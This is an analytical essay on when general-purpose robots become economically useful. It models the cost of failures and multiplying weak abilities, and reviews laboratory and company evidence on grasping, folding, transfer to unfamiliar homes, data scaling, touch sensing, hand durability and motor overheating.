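Software agents do fail in clusters. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of agents that attempted the same tasks repeatedly. In 83 percent of cases, an agent's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent. So some tasks were beyond an agent, and retrying them was mostly a waste of time. Differences in difficulty also make it hard to learn from a success curve whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on, because the long tasks it completes may just be the easy ones.

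In four experiments, Zhao also asked two language models to carry out either a short series of steps or one twice as long. The models did worse on the same opening steps when the series was longer. If robots behave this way, p falls as n rises, and a success rate measured on short tasks would overstate performance on long ones. But these were text tasks, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause much of the effect, so the result may not carry over to robots.

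### What a failure costs

A person can often step in and finish what the robot could not. The robot's value then depends on the cost of that help. Write c for the robot's cost per hour, v for the number of tasks it does per hour while running, f for the share of tasks that fail, t for the hours a person needs to fix one failure, and w for that person's hourly wage. Then

cost per task = c/v + f × t × (w + c).

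The first term pays for the robot's normal work. The second pays for failures, each of which occupies a person and stops the robot.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a person who earns $30 an hour makes 600 picks an hour, at 5 cents each. A robot that costs $8 an hour makes 400, at 2 cents each before failures. It can afford to spend 3 cents per pick on failures. If someone has to walk over and spend six minutes on each one, roughly the average that Knuhtsen and colleagues give for early warehouse robots, a failure costs 0.1 × ($30 + $8) = $3.80. The robot breaks even when

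f = 0.03 / 3.80 = 0.8 percent,

so it must succeed about 99.2 percent of the time. If a remote helper can fix each failure in 20 seconds, a failure costs only 21 cents, and the robot breaks even at about 86 percent.

| Situation | Cost of one failure | Success rate needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six minutes on site | $3.80 | 99.2% |
| Six minutes on site, robot makes 600 picks an hour | $3.80 | 99.0% |
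| Six minutes on site, robot is free | $3.00 | 98.3% |
| Six minutes on site, ten other workers have to stop | $33.80 | 99.9% |
| 20 seconds by a remote helper | $0.21 | 86% |
| 20 seconds by a remote helper, after a two-minute wait | $0.48 | 94% |

A robot with a 95 percent success rate would cost 21 cents per pick in the first situation, four times what a person costs. With the quick remote helper, the same robot would cost about 3 cents per pick. So there is no single success rate at which robots become useful. Making failures quick to fix lowers the required success rate much more than making the robot faster or even free.

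The formula assumes that the helper has other useful work between failures. If a person has to stand beside one robot all day, the pair costs $38 an hour and makes at most 400 picks in that hour, so each pick costs at least 9.5 cents. Each helper needs to cover at least three robots for the robots to compete with people, and more once stoppages are included. The formula also leaves out failures that nobody notices. If one pick in 1,000 sends a customer the wrong item and the return costs $15, that adds 1.5 cents per pick, which is half of the robot's margin.

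Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated how long it took for early picking robots to cost less per pick than a person. It took 3.5 years in online retail, where robots met a wide variety of items, and just over one year in parcel sorting. Parcels are fairly uniform, so a failed pick was less likely to involve an object the robot couldn't handle, and a retry was more likely to work. People also tire when lifting heavy parcels, which made them easier to compete with. At a target of 550 picks an hour, even a robot with 95 percent accuracy made about 520 successful picks.

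To fill in the formula, a buyer needs figures from continuous work, because a success rate from separate trials leaves out the time spent on resets. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which the robot repeats a task for an hour and testers record an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or someone has to stop it. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) reports successful tasks per hour, which combines speed and success. In some of its tests, most failures were timeouts, so a longer time limit would have produced fewer failures but a slower average time per task. For delivery robots, *CostNav* (2025) goes further and measures performance in money, counting remote assistance as a cost.

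### Abilities that multiply

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because one of its thousands of components, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around this idea. A product requires n tasks, and q_i is the expected share of the product's full value that survives task i. If B is output per worker when everyone works perfectly, then, leaving out capital,

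expected output = n × B × q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n.

A q of 0.95 can mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed loss of 5 percent of its value. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent. He also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so a restaurant can't use two mediocre chefs in place of one good one.

The same multiplication applies to a robot that needs several abilities at once. Suppose a household robot can do a job only if five abilities, such as grasping and navigation, all work. If four work 99 percent of the time and the fifth works 50 percent of the time, the robot succeeds 48 percent of the time. Perfecting the four strong abilities would raise its success rate to only 50 percent, while improving the weak one to 80 percent would raise it to 77 percent. The smoothie robot was also limited by one weak action, the one involving strawberries. On the published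 estimates, perfecting every other action would raise its success rate from 34 to about 43 percent, while perfecting the strawberry action would raise it to about 79 percent.

In Kremer's formula, the gain from improving one task is proportional to the product of all the others. Raising grasping from 80 to 90 percent adds about 4 percentage points to the household robot's success if its other four abilities are at 80 percent, and nearly 10 if they are at 99 percent. The robot succeeds about a third of the time with all five abilities at 80 percent, and 95 percent of the time with all five at 99 percent. So progress that seems steady in each laboratory can produce little useful work for years and then a lot of it quickly. This is probably the best theoretical support for the giant-leap strategy. It also means that a forecast for a robot that needs every ability depends on when the last one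 will be ready.

The list of abilities may be incomplete. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that some problems appear only gradually. A car that can't stay in its lane never gets far enough to meet a fire crew blocking the road. Similarly, if a robot drops every cup, its developers won't learn whether it can remember which cupboards it has already filled. This favours small steps, because putting robots to work is one of the few ways to find the missing abilities.

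Kremer's model is about quality. A related one, by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, is about quantity. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), output Y depends on the amounts Y_1 to Y_n of each task that people or machines complete:

Y = (Y_1^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Y_n^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1.

The number σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the inner exponents are negative, so a task that machines do in enormous quantities adds almost nothing to the sum. If every task but one became infinitely plentiful, output would equal the amount of the remaining task, which economists call a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines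 of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had still improved as they did, productivity would have grown 87 percent less by 2023. On this estimate, most of the benefit came from moving machines into new tasks, so making robots better at folding napkins would matter much less than making robots that can do other tasks. The figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call heroic.

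### When a job is 90 percent automated

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and a robot takes over nine. If the worker can spend the whole day on the tenth, output can rise tenfold. This is the weak-link formula with σ = 1/2, which adds up the time each task takes. But if the tenth task comes up unpredictably a few times an hour, someone has to be there when it does. The employer then pays nearly the same wages as before, plus the cost of the robot.

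In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that robots could do 99 percent of many tasks and still need a person on site for the rest. His examples include mining, logging and running cables through crawl spaces. Each site would need someone there because the sites are too far apart for a small group of people to cover them all. Remote helpers can replace a person on site only when the robot is physically able to do the rest of the task. For example, a helper in another city can steer a robot's gripper to a dropped box but can't replace the gripper if it breaks.

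The percentage of a job that a robot can do is a poor guide to how much labour it saves. The saving depends more on whether the robot needs help at predictable times and whether one person can help many robots. A household has only one or two robots and usually no employee to help them, so the last few percent of the job matter much more there than in a warehouse with 50.

### Designing the job around the robot

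Employers can change the job to suit a robot that only mostly works. Warehouses did this with early picking robots. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Amazon kept a quarter of its catalogue on a list of items that robots should not pick. Companies tested the robot on each new item and added the item to the list after five to ten failures. Workers often moved to the tasks before and after the robot's station instead of losing their jobs. Lee describes the same approach in factories, where a person sets a box of parts beside a simple fixed robot so that the factory doesn't have to buy one that walks.

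Unreliable robots could also be useful in the early steps of production. In a version of Kremer's model where workers complete the steps one after another, the most reliable workers should do the last steps, because a late mistake destroys a more valuable product. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands. A company could likewise use unreliable robots to unload and sort materials, and leave final assembly to people.

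*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how firms combine steps done by AI with steps done by people. The AI can do several consecutive steps as a chain, and a person checks only the final result. Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person four minutes. The AI works instantly, checking its result takes four minutes however many steps it covers, and the AI starts again if the result is wrong. Below about 69 percent success per step, the firm does best without the AI, so improving from 50 to 65 percent saves no time. At 80 percent, the firm gives the AI all five steps, and the job takes about 12 minutes of a person's time instead of 20. At 90 percent, it takes about 7.

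The model also implies that an AI is more useful when the steps it can do are next to each other, since every gap requires another check. Demirer and colleagues found evidence of this in data on office and other work, where people used AI for runs of neighbouring steps. The model fits robots less well because their mistakes can be harder to undo. It is easy to start a draft report again, but a robot that fails at the fourth step may already have cut the board too short.

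Some failures do so little harm that all this is unnecessary. Garett Jones argues in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* that Kremer's model describes only part of the economy. In the "foolproof" part, two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Folding laundry at home is close to this, as Levine's example of the misfolded shirt suggests. Two slow robots that sometimes refold a shirt could replace one good robot, but this wouldn't work with robots that sometimes drop a patient. Foolproof jobs are therefore natural first markets, but success in them is little evidence that robots are ready for other jobs.

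Partial automation can also make the remaining worker more productive. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a worker divides a fixed time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better, so pay can rise. Automating one task also changes the value of automating the others, and a firm may have to automate several together before any of it is profitable. In Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Weak Links, Strong Predictions*, economists discussing such models conclude that weak links matter a lot for an individual worker, while substitution and reorganisation matter more across the economy. For example, a restaurant that can't get a robot to chop herbs can buy them already chopped.

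These replies show that robots with serious gaps can still be worth buying, but they give less support to the claim that such robots will become general. As customers get better at working around a robot's weaknesses, its paid work does less to fix them. When a warehouse keeps a quarter of its items away from the robots, the robots never fail at handling those items, but they also collect no data on them. The robot company then has a profitable product but no data on the hardest part of the job, unless it pays to collect that data separately.

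## What laboratory tests show about handling objects and coping with the unfamiliar

Laboratory results cover many of the hard cases that paid deployments avoid, because developers can test robots on jobs that nobody would yet pay a robot to do. In February 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks and placed each in one of its five stages. For each task, it considered the best-performing robot of any shape.

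| Stage | Handling objects | Getting around |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash | |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
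| Production | Picking items of varying weight and fragility | Inspecting things underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, compared with one of the eleven object-handling tasks. Epoch AI's explanation is that robots succeed where their surroundings are controlled or small errors matter little. Most housework is done in uncontrolled surroundings where small errors do matter.

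Newer results strengthen two entries in the third row. Sunday Robotics, a start-up developing a household robot, reports that its model ACT-2 folded garments successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The humanoid company Figure has had its robot make beds in homes it had never entered. Both were trials, so neither task moves up to the next stage, which requires robots to do the job for real users.

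### What broad training adds

The Toyota Research Institute ran the largest comparison that Epoch AI cites. Its researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model for each task and compared it with specialists, networks that had learned only that task. Across 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. This suggests that a company selling one robot for one job usually won't get better performance from a network trained only on that job. But the pretrained model still needed data for each task, so it offered only a better starting point.

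A second experiment is more interesting because an outsider chose the tasks. In September 2025, Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set household challenges at bronze, silver and gold levels, each meant to require an ability that robots lacked. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 challenges in about three months, including washing a greasy pan, spreading peanut butter and unlocking a door with a key.

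*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, which it had already trained on broad robot data. On average, the robots completed a task 52 percent of the time and got 72 percent of the way through. The researchers then fine-tuned an ordinary model of images and text with no robot pretraining. It never completed a task and got 9 percent of the way on average. This second model also knew what a sock or a pan looks like, so general knowledge from the internet can't explain the difference, and the robot pretraining must have supplied most of the ability.

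Holson had thought that handling peanut butter would need force sensing and that turning a sock inside out would need a hand with many fingers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as writing, "I was wrong on all those counts." The robots used cameras and pincer grippers. The two gold tasks they missed were physically impossible for them because, for example, the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

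The robots were slow, and probably dependent on familiar conditions. Epoch AI estimates that they took about five times as long as a person to use the key and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. It also noticed that the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests the robot had learned those particular locks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson warned that a different table, different lighting and a different sock might make the robot fail. He said each step toward generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

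Holson has since published a harder set of challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. One is to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, and another is to cook an egg. No company appears to have announced a success yet. The egg toss is a clever choice because the egg is in the air for about half a second. π0.7, the model described earlier, follows each plan for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before switching to a new one, so it might get only one chance to correct its aim.

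### Grasping and inserting

Grasping is the handling ability closest to being solved. Roboticists told Epoch AI that its reliability is above 99 percent, and possibly 99.9 percent, in warehouses arranged around the robots. Results are a little worse when the work is more varied. In an uncut one-hour video, Figure's humanoid turned over boxes, padded envelopes and plastic bags on a conveyor belt so a scanner could read them. It succeeded about 95 percent of the time and took about four times as long as a worker. It handled cardboard roughly and plastic gently, but Figure did not test it on other types of package.

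Inserting one object into another is harder, and the results depend more on the details. One research robot plugged in four kinds of computer connector without failing, taking 27 seconds each time. The connectors were rigid, whereas a cable twists and sags. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99 percent reliability at human speed, but those ports are easy to reach. Nobody had tried Epoch AI's full task, which is to connect at least three kinds of cable inside a cramped PC case so that the computer starts.

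Shoe-lacing tests give a rough idea of how much harder variety makes a task. Google DeepMind's robot laced a shoe 70 percent of the time in an easy version of the task, after 2,000 demonstrations. In a messier version it succeeded 40 percent of the time, despite 3,000 demonstrations. ByteDance's robot got laces through the eyelets 83 percent of the time but took about five times as long as a person. Neither company showed its robot lacing a different kind of shoe.

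This lack of transfer matters more for insertion than for grasping. A robot that can only pick up boxes is useful in a warehouse, but few people would pay for a robot that can open only one lock. If a factory needs the same part inserted thousands of times, conventional automation can probably do it faster.

### Soft objects

Robots have improved quickly at folding cloth. Physical Intelligence reports 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans, which take the robot at least ten times as long as a person. Its π0.6 model also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The robotics company Sunday has a higher success rate of 99.1 percent, or about one failure in every 112 garments.

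Some of this progress came from methods that developers had built for other work. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* reports that the network that sorted packages learned to fold towels with no change to its design, only new training data. The company's *Helix Living Room Tidy* reports the same for a later model that learned to clear up a living room.

Progress on cloth has not carried over to every soft object. Physical Intelligence's robot opened a dog-waste bag and pulled it over its gripper, which Holson had rated a silver-medal task. But when Epoch AI looked at taking out the trash, a chore that takes a person two minutes, it found no robot that had closed a bag or lifted one out of an indoor bin. Tesla's Optimus had dropped a bag into an outdoor bin, and a one-armed robot from Loki Robotics had carried one out of a building by elevator.

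### Familiar jobs in unfamiliar homes

Epoch AI's two best examples of transfer came from Physical Intelligence. One was the 50 items of laundry, and the other was π0.5, a model that learned from about 104 homes and then tidied bedrooms and kitchens in new ones. It did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try. The tests covered only three new homes, according to *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, an online commentary on the model.

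Figure ran a much larger test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoids put away toys, fold towels and make beds. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, posted four hours of video. The robots ran a model called Helix 2.5. Figure first trained the model on Index, the company's large collection of recordings of people going about their work, then adapted it to each of the three jobs with separate data.

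According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, none of that data came from the test homes or included the objects in them. Figure calls this "zero-shot", though only the homes and objects were new, since the robots had practised all three jobs elsewhere. To pass, the robot had to put every toy in the basket, fold all four towels and put them in the basket, or leave the bed properly made, depending on the job. A trial failed if the robot ran out of time or a person had to step in for safety.

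| Job | Successes in 140 trials | Success rate | Equivalent rate per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make the bed | 94 | 67% | |
| Fold four towels | 87 | 62% | 89% per towel |
| Put away 13 to 15 toys | 56 | 40% | 94% per toy |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats each item as an independent attempt. It suggests that toys were the easiest objects to handle, and that the robots failed at tidying more often because each trial had so many toys. The success rate over all 420 trials was 56 percent.

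An otherwise identical model that was not trained on Index succeeded 9 percent of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of Index, because the other model started from random values and was trained only on data for the three jobs. Most companies start from a network already trained on images and text, as Figure did with its previous model, Helix 02. The experiment is good evidence that recordings of people help a lot compared with no pretraining, but it does not show how much they add to the usual pretraining on images and text.

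爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did at a single familiar site, with half as much data for the jobs. Helix 02 also needed data from the place where it would work. Since Helix 02 failed about as often on familiar ground, the new homes may not have been the main cause of Helix 2.5's failures. The π0.5 result suggests the same. The comparison is not conclusive, because Helix 2.5 is a newer model and might have done better with data from each home. But it suggests that, for these jobs, ordinary reliability is now at least as big a problem as transfer.

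Two rival roboticists criticised the result. Tony Zhao, co-founder of Sunday, made the fair point that useful work requires both transfer and reliability, and that Figure's robots failed nearly half the time. At Sunday's reported rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row 96 percent of the time, although Figure's robots had the harder job of working in unfamiliar homes. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoids, took the numbers as proof that imitation learning doesn't generalise at all, because a system that generalises works every time, wherever it is. That standard mixes up transfer and reliability. A robot that failed half the time in its own laboratory and half the time everywhere else would not meet it, even though its skills had transferred perfectly.

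### Will more data fix it?

Figure thinks the failures are largely a matter of scale. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the one before, and kept everything else the same. With every doubling, the model got better at predicting the next movement. The first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes a similar pattern in a project called EgoScale.

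A model can predict movements well and still fail to finish a job. The two success rates, 9 and 56 percent, are too few to estimate how much more data a robot would need to reach 90 percent. Epoch AI thinks a robot that could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90 percent reliability would have a large consumer market, even at around $20,000.

If scaling up data does work, Figure can collect a lot of it. Figure's *Introducing Index* says its app takes in 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. That is more than twice what the imaginary fleet of 1,000 working robots would record. The video is also more varied. Every 1,000 hours include 373 different tasks and 116 different places, which is more places than π0.5's entire set of homes. This seriously challenges the idea that a company needs paid robots to gather varied data.

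It also weakens Figure's assurance that no test task made up more than 1.9 percent of the Index data. That share of a single day's uploads would be about 800 hours, while Physical Intelligence used under nine hours for most of Holson's tasks. Helix 2.5's training data may therefore include a very large number of examples of people making beds.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Pei describes a project, Liber-0, in which 10,000 hours of recordings from people wearing sensor gloves were more useful than 2 million hours of web video. Another project, DexWild, found that a robot did worse when trained on five parts human data to one part robot data than on two parts to one. So a company can't keep adding video of people and expect steady improvement. The right mix probably depends on the robot too, since Liber-0 found that more human-like robots learned more from the same recordings.

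### New jobs from a single demonstration

Helix 2.5 did familiar jobs in new places. Learning a new job is a different kind of transfer and usually takes many demonstrations. Tying shoelaces took thousands. The one-demonstration models that Generalist and Skild AI announced in August 2026 could remove most of that data collection if they work across a wide range of jobs. They would then also undermine Beard's premise that somebody has to collect data for each kind of job.

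The significance of the announcements depends on what the robot had already learned. If a model can already open drawers, pick up cutlery and close lids, one demonstration of packing a picnic basket only has to show which of these actions to take and in what order. A demonstration can't supply a skill the model lacks. For example, a robot that has never felt a screw tighten won't learn the right force by watching someone use a screwdriver. One-demonstration learning therefore partly measures how broad the pretraining was, as those who favor developing general ability first would predict.

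The number of demonstrations also does not show how often the robot then succeeds, or whether it would succeed in a different room. In a convincing test, an outsider would choose the tasks after the company had finished training. The robot would get one demonstration of each task and then attempt it many times, with different objects and in another building. Epoch AI's cooking task includes a milder version of this test, in which a robot that can already make spaghetti bolognese has to learn carbonara from fewer than ten demonstrations. As of February, no robot had attempted it.

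Expectations are rising anyway. 极客公园 reports that GPT-6 has changed what some roboticists mean by generalisation. When given a task it was not trained for, GPT-6 infers the goal from context, tries something and corrects itself, whereas most robot models may keep repeating a movement that has already failed.

A third kind of transfer is to a new robot body. This would matter a great deal to a company with several types of machine, because each could learn from the others. Researchers designed *RDT2* to control robot arms it had not trained on. They collected more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations for it with a handheld gripper that people carried into different homes. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that as its models grew larger, they became able to learn from video of people. Pei's survey, however, finds little evidence that skills which depend on contact, such as turning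 a screw, carry over between hands of different shapes without further training.

### Memory and long jobs

Some long jobs need very little memory. A robot putting away toys can look at the floor to see what is left. Watering plants takes more memory, because a pot often looks much the same before and after. A robot without memory could water the same plant twice and miss the next one. π0.7 receives images going back about six seconds, so any older information has to come from its instructions.

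Developers have started to work on this. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks lasting more than ten minutes. Ordinary language models are also good at keeping track of a plan, and Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose. Holson told Scientific American that planning was never the difficult part, though. A language model can easily list the steps for making tea, but the robot still has to pick up the teapot and fill it.

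Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher on its own in four minutes. The robot performed 61 actions in a row, including closing a drawer with its hip. Figure believes this was the longest and most complex task any humanoid had done autonomously. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure did not give an error rate or say how many attempts the robot needed.

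That omission matters a lot when a task takes 61 actions. A robot that succeeds at 99 percent of actions would finish about half of its attempts, and one that succeeds at 95 percent would finish only about one in 23, but a viewer could not tell the two robots apart from their best videos.

Longer jobs also combine abilities that companies have mostly shown separately. Epoch AI divides cleaning a kitchen into loading the dishwasher, putting things away and wiping the surfaces. Robots have done parts of all three, but none has done the whole job. Cooking adds time pressure and mistakes that can't be undone, such as overcooking an egg. A robot may also have to detect that the pasta is ready while it is busy with the sauce. The robots that Epoch AI reviewed could make a peanut butter sandwich or cook meat on a griddle, sometimes with a person preparing the ingredients. None had made a complete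 pasta dish or a salad, apart from specialised kitchen machines.

### Are these separate bottlenecks?

The experiments above suggest that the abilities a general-purpose robot needs are partly linked, so it may not have to wait for a separate breakthrough in each. Holson chose tasks that he thought needed different advances, in touch, fingers and waterproofing. One pretrained model was a good starting point for nearly all of them, while the model without robot pretraining could do none. Index likewise helped with jobs as different as walking around after toys and straightening a duvet.

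This is encouraging for the giant-leap strategy, because a method that slightly improves each of the several abilities a job requires can make success on the whole job much more likely. So far, though, success rates have risen from almost zero to only about half. Rates above 99 percent have come from much narrower tests.

| Test | Range of work | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dyna's napkin robot | One kind of item in one set-up | 99.4% |
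| Sunday's ACT-2 | Garments | 99.1% |
| Physical Intelligence's laundry robot | T-shirts and shorts | 95% |
| Physical Intelligence's laundry robot | Harder items such as jeans | 75% |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | Three jobs in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| Physical Intelligence on Holson's challenges | Keys, tools, cloth, wet sponges and more | 52% |

The companies scored their tests differently, so small gaps in this table mean little. Overall, pretraining seems to give robots a rough version of many abilities, and developers have then made particular abilities reliable by concentrating on them. Physical Intelligence notes that it did not do everything it could to raise its success rates on Holson's tasks, and its work with reinforcement learning suggests it could have raised them. But it would have been doing so one task at a time, which is close to the small-step strategy.

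Pretraining also doesn't help every ability equally. Robots are far better at grasping and folding than at inserting flexible cables. Hardly anyone has measured memory, and a robot could become excellent at most housework while still being unable to remember which chores it had done.

### How much a few hundred trials can tell a buyer

Companies ran nearly all of these tests on their own robots, and usually chose the tasks. Figure took some care to be fair by testing the models blind, presumably so that the testers did not know which one was running, and by publishing its failures. But it also chose the three jobs and the homes, and placed the objects. 极客公园's reporter thought the 30 homes looked like well-lit show flats. In the tidying video, a person hands the robot its basket, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

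The samples are also small. With 56 successes in 140 tidying trials, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 32 to 48 percent, even if the trials were treated as independent. They were not fully independent because each home hosted about 14 of the 420 trials, and awkward furniture in one home could have spoiled several. Results from thirty homes in one wealthy region are also weak evidence about homes elsewhere.

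Pei warns that completing a task doesn't show that a robot did it physically correctly or is ready to deploy. A robot can put a glass away but crack it. Pei recommends that researchers record force, damage and interventions as well as success. He also points out that partial-credit scores are more lenient than success rates. Physical Intelligence's 72 percent is a partial-credit score, not the share of tasks the robots finished.

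Rare failures are the hardest to measure. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs to see about 3,000 successes in a row, since 0.999^3000 is about 5 percent. Figure's robot took just over five minutes to fold four towels. At that speed, Figure's 420 trials would have taken about 35 hours, and 3,000 attempts would take more than 250. A robot working 20 hours a day for a customer would reach 250 hours in under two weeks.

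## Limits of the robot's body

A 250-hour test requires a robot that can run that long, but some humanoids have to pause after 15 minutes. Better AI can't fix an overheated motor or a broken cable. Understanding AI points out that such engineering problems don't necessarily get easier when AI progress speeds up, so forecasts depend partly on how many of the remaining bottlenecks are physical.

### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

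Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that training on video alone won't make robots dexterous, because human dexterity depends on touch. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman picked a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took four times as long, repeatedly failing to pick up a match and then fumbling to turn it round. She could still see the matches and feel forces in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some of them detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip.

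Brooks then argues that the data used to train robots lacks touch. Before neural networks learned to recognise speech, telephone engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs to hear. Nobody has a comparable method for recording touch, storing it and playing it back. Video doesn't capture touch, and neither do most teleoperated demonstrations, because the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. If Brooks is right, collecting more video and more demonstrations of this kind won't help.

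Readers of the essay replied that other signals might replace touch. One mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that factory work and nursing demand more than she can do, and that nobody without touch can find an object by feel in the inner pocket of a bag. Another reader suggested infrared, ultrasonic and other sensors. Brooks did not object to those, because he was criticizing the plan, which he attributed to Tesla and Figure, to rely on ordinary cameras.

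Robots can do more with cameras than his argument suggests, since Physical Intelligence's robots spread peanut butter without force sensors. However, Understanding AI notes that the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of Holson's tasks. The woman with numb fingertips also succeeded eventually, but took much longer. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since robots are slow for other reasons too. But touch may matter more for speed and reliability than for whether a robot can do a task at all.

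Experiments with multi-fingered hands give more direct evidence about touch. In one system that Pei describes, adding touch sensors to the fingertips raised success by 25 percent on average. Another team cut the number of touch sensors on a hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93 percent of its performance. Some hands detect contact without skin sensors, by measuring the current their actuators draw or the stretch of the tendons that move the fingers. So touch helps, but robots may need far fewer sensors than people have, at least for the tasks tested so far. Brooks thinks some of the sensing still has to be in the skin. Figure, one of the companies he criticised, now makes fingertips that it says can register a force of 3 grams.

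Brooks's point about data has held up better. Manufacturers use several kinds of touch sensor, which Pei considers a major obstacle to reusing one hand's touch data on another. Touch sensing on the rest of the body is less developed. People carry bulky objects against their arms and chest, and *Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (Gu, 2026) describes a sensing suit, costing about $4,000, that helps a humanoid do this with objects such as a yoga ball. Gu warns that large sensor arrays drift out of calibration, and that sensors on the lower body would have to survive heavy loads and knocks.

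### How long a hand lasts

The pincer gripper dates from the 1960s and is still the most common robot hand. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. Price is becoming less of an obstacle. A hand with 22 independently driven joints now sells for about $6,500, while the Shadow hand, long a standard in research, costs more than $100,000.

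Pei regards durability as the first bottleneck to deployment. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. Makers rate the leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, so at that pace the hands would last between 30 and 62 days. Pei cautions that the estimate is rough because the ratings may assume lighter loads or a different definition of failure. For example, a $6,500 hand that lasted 30 days at 20 hours a day would cost about $11 an hour to replace, more than the $8 an hour assumed for a whole robot in the earlier picking example.

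Engineers are trying to make multi-fingered hands more durable. The joints of ORCA, an open-source hand, pop out before they break, and the hand ran for 10,000 cycles without a failure, but that is only about one day of warehouse work. A pincer has far fewer parts to break, so it may be the better product for many jobs even when a multi-fingered hand could do more.

### Heat and batteries

In 2025, researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system that lets a person control a humanoid's whole body by moving their own. It worked well, but the robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous operation, especially during tasks that required crouching. Understanding AI reports that the robot would shut down and collapse if the researchers ran it too long.

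Crouching heats a robot's knee motors because they have to hold up its weight while the knees are bent. A motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. Doubling the load on a knee therefore produces about four times as much heat, even if the robot is standing still.

On a podcast in July 2026, Knuhtsen gave figures for Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids. The table compares them with Agility's battery figures for its new humanoid, Digit 5, from Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

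| Robot | Work | Pause | Reason for the pause | Share of time working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G1 a year or two earlier, carrying a light box | At most 5 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | Heat | 8–14% |
| G1 in July 2026 | 5 to 15 minutes | 10 minutes | Heat | 33–60% |
| Digit 5, as announced | 90 minutes | 9 minutes | Charging | 91% |

Unitree achieved the improvement by changing the G1's design, so overheating is not a fixed limit. It may also be worse in Unitree's robots than in others. Unitree keeps its prices low by using cheaper components, and outsiders know more about its robots' faults because so many researchers buy them.

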